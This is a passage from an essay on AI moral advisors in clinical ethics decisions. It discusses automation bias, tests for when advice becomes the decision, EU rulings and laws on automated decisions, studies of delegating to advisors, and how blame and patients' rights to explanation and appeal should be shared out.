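Volkman and Gabriels compare the record of a dialogue to a book that the user co-writes and edits. The dialysis doctor's record would show what he thought at first, what changed his mind, and when. If the intensive care committee hadn't decided before the hearing, it could use such a record to show this to the family, which it couldn't do with a justification written afterwards.

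CREA also saves every run, but it records what the models generated. A doctor who forwards this record to the family shows that somebody could give reasons for his decision, but not whether he understood them or acted on them. The Socratic transcript includes the doctor's own answers, which he can defend himself, while CREA's record includes nothing from him unless he has added his own view.

Keeping a record could also make the dialogue worse. The doctor's most useful answer was that he didn't know what the woman expected to happen. He might not have typed it if he had thought a lawyer would read it.

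The transcript's main use to the patient may be to show her what is missing. If she finds that nobody asked about her brother, she can tell the doctor about him and ask whether that changes anything. Saving good answers doesn't make them better reasons for the decision, which can still be a bad one even if the transcript is neat.

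## When advice becomes the decision, and who answers for it

All these designs leave the last word to a person. A doctor with the last word may catch a mistake, or know something about the patient that nobody entered into the system. The patient can also try to change the doctor's mind, and the doctor answers for the decision if it goes wrong. But a doctor who only signs a decision can still be blamed for it, so a hospital can have a doctor's name on every decision even if its doctors have stopped making them.

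In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 German doctors training in general practice. Nearly half used AI every day, mostly for diagnoses and questions about drugs. Fourteen said that the decision stays with the doctor. Seven, including five of those fourteen, saw a danger that doctors would accept plausible answers uncritically. Three admitted that AI answers had strongly influenced them, or nearly had. Some pointed out that a doctor in general practice often has no senior colleague to ask, which makes AI more useful and harder to resist. The interviews concerned medical questions more than ethical ones, and they can't show how often these doctors rejected an answer.

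### Four tests

Advice has become a decision in all but name when the decider no longer has a real chance to reject it, or never uses that chance. Four questions help to tell:

1. Could the decider have refused?
2. Did the decider have the time and information to disagree?
3. Would disagreeing have cost the decider anything?
4. How often do deciders disagree?

A rule that staff must follow the system fails the first test because it turns every recommendation into a command. Software can have the same effect without a rule, for example if the treatment order form offers only the option the system recommended.

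The transplant surgeon at 3 a.m. is free to refuse the system's advice but has no time to look for a reason to refuse it. More time wouldn't help a doctor who sees only a final score, because he can't tell what the system took into account. A doctor also needs to know enough about the subject to notice a mistake.

The burden of overriding a recommendation is easier to overlook. Suppose the doctor can accept a recommendation with one click but has to justify a refusal in writing. He is 80% sure that the system is wrong about the dialysis patient. If he follows it and she comes to harm, he can point to the hospital's own system. If he overrides it, he has a one in five chance of being wrong and having to face the family alone. Following the recommendation is therefore safer for him, even though overriding it is better for her. The hospital could make the two choices less unequal for him by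 asking for a short reason for either one.

A low rate of disagreement between doctors and the system proves little on its own, because the system may be excellent or the cases easy. The hospital needs a baseline. Suppose doctors disagree with the system in 22 cases out of 100 when they write down their own view first, but in only 2 out of 100 when they read the recommendation first. The recommendation then probably determined the decision in most of the 20 cases that make up the difference.

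An average override rate can also hide what happens in the cases that matter most. Suppose the system recommends intensive care for 80 patients and advises against it for 20. If staff overrule 16 of the 80 recommendations for intensive care and none of the 20 against it, the overall rate is 16%. That looks reassuring, but the system's advice became the decision for all 20 patients it advised against admitting to intensive care.

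These tests help to establish who decides, but not whether the decisions are good. With the error rates assumed earlier, a system that differs from the doctor in 22 cases out of 100 is right in 16 of those 22, so patients may well do better if doctors defer to it. In that case, the hospital should say that the system decides and accept the duties that come with this, instead of presenting its output as advice.

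A doctor may also pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. He has the authority and time to reject a recommendation, and nothing to lose by doing so, but he accepts every one out of habit. He has a real choice, so he can be blamed for not using it. But the result for the patient is much the same as if the machine had decided, and she needs the same protection.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

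European judges have already had to decide when an output counts as a decision even though it leaves the final choice to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates for lenders how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When she asked what the agency held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its partners made the actual decisions, and the maker of a moral advisor could say the same of its users.

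Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in principle prohibits decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and affect that person legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a person's credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court in the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

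The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score to OQ, even though it could. The bank might owe OQ an explanation, but it couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling rests mainly on the fourth test. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding that low scores led lenders to refuse loans. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the same score from the same software might have counted only as preparation for a decision. The judges did not say how often a bank must depart from a score before the score stops counting as a decision. The finding also covered only low scores.

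A hospital that buys a moral advisor from a company could be in a similar position. The company knows how the system reaches its recommendations, while the hospital decides what to do with them. If staff almost never depart from the advice, a patient could argue that the advice is itself an automated decision about her. In that case the hospital would need her explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and safeguards either way, because Article 22 restricts automated decisions based on health data even more tightly. It is unclear how far the ruling extends beyond credit, but it would probably not cover a system that only prompts the doctor to ask the patient what she expects to happen without dialysis.

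Article 22 still applies as written, but it may change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendment would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the change was missing from the member states' first compromise draft. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that by October 2026 the member states had settled their position on the wider package, but the European Parliament had not.

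### A duty to know about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The article mentions this bias especially for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

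Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on providers. Such awareness may not achieve much. In the bridge experiments, people underestimated how much the advice had influenced them, and a doctor who has heard of automation bias can easily suppose that it affects his colleagues but not him.

Article 14 covers the first two tests, the power to refuse and the ability to understand, fairly well. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers training, authority and support, which should make it easier to disagree. Neither article requires anyone to count how often overseers disagree. For one kind of biometric identification, the Act goes beyond raising awareness and requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An ethics committee could copy this by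 having two members judge a case before either sees the recommendation.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products.

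Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act was written with moral advice in mind. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists education, employment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses, but not ethics. The Act's full list also covers the triage of emergency patients, so a system that recommends who gets the last intensive care bed might count as high-risk. A system that advises on whether to raise dialysis again is harder to classify. Jason's chatbot would almost certainly fall outside the high-risk rules when he asks it about his sister-in-law.

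### Whom people would consult and whom they would let act

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, examined how much control people would give an advisor. They had 121 people in the United States and Britain fill in a questionnaire about their values, then built three advisors for each of them. Take a woman who cares more about other people than about achievement, and who has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The advisors would tell her:

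| Recommendation | Reason given | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | Being there strengthens your reputation | 29% |

The shares cover all eight dilemmas in the study and show which advisor people said they would want to ask. People most often chose the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They had to choose one of the three, so random choices would have given each advisor about 33%.

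This suggests that people may want an advisor to make the case they would otherwise neglect, as long as it appeals to what they care about. But the researchers used the questionnaire to infer which advice was "opposite" and didn't ask participants what they would actually do. A caring person may have wanted to stay at home all along, in which case the supposedly opposing advisor agreed with her. Park and colleagues acknowledge that people's measured values may not match their decisions.

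Participants then considered new tasks, such as responding to a conflict with someone close to them or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisors would recommend. They no longer clearly preferred any of the three advisors. They refused to use any advisor in 12% of choices about consulting one and in 38% of choices about letting one act for them. They also refused in 27% of choices about having an advisor draft a message they could edit, but those choices involved different situations. All the choices were hypothetical.

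Some caution about letting a machine act alone is justified, because the user can't stop a mistake and the person affected can't respond before it happens. The difference between advising and acting is smaller if people mostly accept advice anyway. In the earlier example, the doctor stopped at most 2 of the system's 20 errors, so letting it act alone would add at most 2 wrong decisions in a hundred. The patient would also lose the conversation in which she might have mentioned her brother, which may matter more.

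This caution also seems to depend too little on who is affected. Park and colleagues found that people refused to let an advisor act almost as often in their own personal communication (37%) as in tasks that affected others, such as screening candidates (40%). The job applicant has more reason to want a human involved than the person who delegated the screening. In 62% of all these choices, people would have let some advisor act after seeing only its replies to eight short dilemmas.

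Participants whose values favored one option less strongly were also more willing to consult an advisor. The third with the weakest preferences refused to do so in 5% of choices, compared with 17% for the third with the strongest. So the people who ask for advice may well be the ones it can most easily sway.

### The Andersons' rule

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who helped create MedEthEx, recommend keeping humans in the loop when "the ethics is not agreed upon". They mention this only as an example of where machines should not act, but it can serve as a rule that a machine should not act alone on a question that divides ethicists.

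Under this rule, software could block an order that nearly everyone would condemn, such as one to sedate the dialysis patient and treat her by force. It could not decide by itself how many more times the doctor may try to persuade her. The rule makes sense because a machine can't establish a track record on questions where competent people disagree.

Agreement among ethicists is not enough, though. Nearly all ethicists accept that a competent patient's fully autonomous refusal is final, but a machine still has to recognise when a refusal is fully autonomous, and MedEthEx relied on the doctor for that. Ethicists can also agree on something that is wrong or that most patients reject.

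Agreement among ethicists isn't always necessary either. Suppose a public body consults patients and then decides how many points a kidney patient should get for each year on the waiting list. Ethicists may still disagree about the number, but software could apply it without a doctor approving each calculation, because people chose the number by a fair procedure and the software only carries out their decision. The Andersons' rule would be better if it allowed machines to act on such decisions, provided that someone checks the facts and hears appeals.

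Putting a human in the loop may also achieve little. Ben Byford argues in the same paper that in many fields people can't react fast enough to make a considered decision, and he cites research suggesting that passengers in self-driving cars may not stay alert. A hospital that gives doctors thirty seconds to approve a recommendation follows the Andersons' rule literally but defeats its purpose. The rule should therefore also cover advice that fails the four tests.

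### Who is to blame

The Andersons want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who designed and built it. This is straightforward when the machine acts alone. When the machine is an advisor, there is also a person who took the advice and an institution that supplied it.

Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022), in *Blame It on the AI?*, ask whether the advisor itself could be morally responsible. Drawing on Aristotle and later philosophers, they set out four conditions for responsibility and conclude that a machine moral advisor doesn't qualify. A user therefore can't hand responsibility to it. They add that using an advisor might increase the user's responsibility by making the user aware of more facts. If a system tells the doctor that nobody has asked the woman why she thinks she doesn't need dialysis, and he ignores this, he can no longer say it hadn't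 occurred to him. Uszkai, Voinea and Gibea (2021), in *Responsibility Attribution Problems in Companies*, likewise argue that managers should not use moral advisors to offload responsibility for business decisions.

If the machine isn't to blame, we still have to decide which people are. Keles (2025) describes how everyone involved can deny responsibility. The user can say they didn't fully understand the system, the designer can say they assumed people would use it responsibly, and the AI can't be blamed because it isn't conscious. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, adds that the more we treat these systems as human, the more easily their makers can escape responsibility.

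Asking what each party could have foreseen and prevented helps to assign responsibility. Suppose the system recommends accepting the woman's refusal, the doctor does so, and she dies. An inquiry finds that the system had treated four recorded explanations as proof that she understood her illness. The developer chose that shortcut and could have tested it on patients who had heard an explanation without understanding it. The hospital bought the system without checking how it handled refusals, gave doctors ten minutes per case, and asked them for written reasons only when they disagreed with the system. The doctor could have checked her understanding by asking her one question.

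All three may be seriously to blame, because the doctor's carelessness does not make the developer any less careless. Compensation does have to be divided, since the family should not receive the full sum three times, and a court may have to set the shares. The more clearly the doctor's situation failed the first three tests, the smaller his share should be and the larger the hospital's, because the hospital decided how much time he had and what consequences he would face for disagreeing.

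The doctor's request for advice can't excuse the developer for what happened to the dialysis patient, because she never asked the system for anything. Hobbes would have excused the developer. He thought that nobody who asks for counsel can fairly punish the person who gives it, because asking permits the counsellor to say what he thinks best. That is reasonable if the person who asked also suffers the harm, but here the doctor asked and the patient was harmed.

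### Whether following advice is an excuse

Aristotle recognised two main grounds for excusing someone, force and ignorance, which match the first three tests quite closely. A doctor who could not refuse, or who would have lost his job for refusing, acted under some degree of compulsion. A doctor who lacked the time or information to disagree acted in ignorance. But Aristotle did not excuse people whose ignorance was their own fault, so a doctor who had a free afternoon but didn't talk to his patient can't plead ignorance.

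Someone who follows mistaken advice is easier to excuse when the mistake is about facts than when it is about values. If a system with a good record overestimates the woman's chance of surviving without dialysis, the doctor has good grounds for believing it. If it recommends sedating her because her refusal is inconvenient, he cannot be excused for following it, however good its record, because any doctor should see that this is wrong. Following the system may be an understandable mistake in cases between these extremes, such as when it gives slightly too little weight to a refusal.

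The doctor may be excused from blame because he did everything reasonable, but he still has to answer for the decision because it was his. He may owe the family an account of what happened and an admission that the advice was wrong, and owe the hospital a report so that it can correct the system. If he can tell the family only what the system recommended, the person who put the system in place should be there to answer for it too.

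### What the hospital owes people who never chose the advisor

The doctor agreed to work with the system, or at least for a hospital that uses it, but the patient probably did not agree to its use. On the fair-procedure account, her hospital owes her a process that she can see and challenge.

A patient can't challenge advice she doesn't know about. Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people to tell those people. Digital Policy Alert lists this among the rights that will have a fixed starting date under the 2026 amendment. A doctor doesn't have to mention every use of a chatbot. If it only reminded him to ask an obvious question, the patient loses nothing by not knowing. If it recommended a decision about her care, he should tell her, even if he thinks he would have decided the same way, because he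 could easily be wrong about that.

European law gives some guidance on what an explanation must contain. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, describes a mobile phone operator that refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The judges held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could help. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

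For the dialysis patient, an explanation of this kind might be: "If the notes had mentioned your brother, the system would have recommended accepting your refusal." She would then know exactly what to dispute, but somebody who understands the case would still have to tell her why his experience should matter that much and why she should have had to mention him.

The right to this explanation also depends on whether the output counts as an automated decision. Under data protection law, a customer who is automatically refused a €10 phone contract may have a clearer claim to an explanation than a patient whose doctor signed off on a recommendation after a glance. The patient may have other rights, but the hospital should give her reasons without first making her prove how little thought the doctor gave the recommendation.

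She also needs someone who can change the decision. Under the GDPR, people subject to most permitted automated decisions can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. These rights would help her little if the reviewer just ran the system again, or read its recommendation before hearing her. Some objections also need to reach people outside the ward. A doctor can add a missing fact, but only the hospital can change a rule about who must justify disagreeing, and perhaps only the developer can change a moral filter that blocks a particular recommendation.

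An appeal also has to come in time to change the decision. The dialysis patient may have days, but the family of the patient who didn't get the intensive care bed may have had minutes. The hospital should let patients and the public challenge the system before it is put into use, and should review individual cases afterwards. A review can't get that family the bed, but it could find that the system ranked their father lower for a reason nobody at the hospital is prepared to defend, and the hospital could then stop the system from doing so again.
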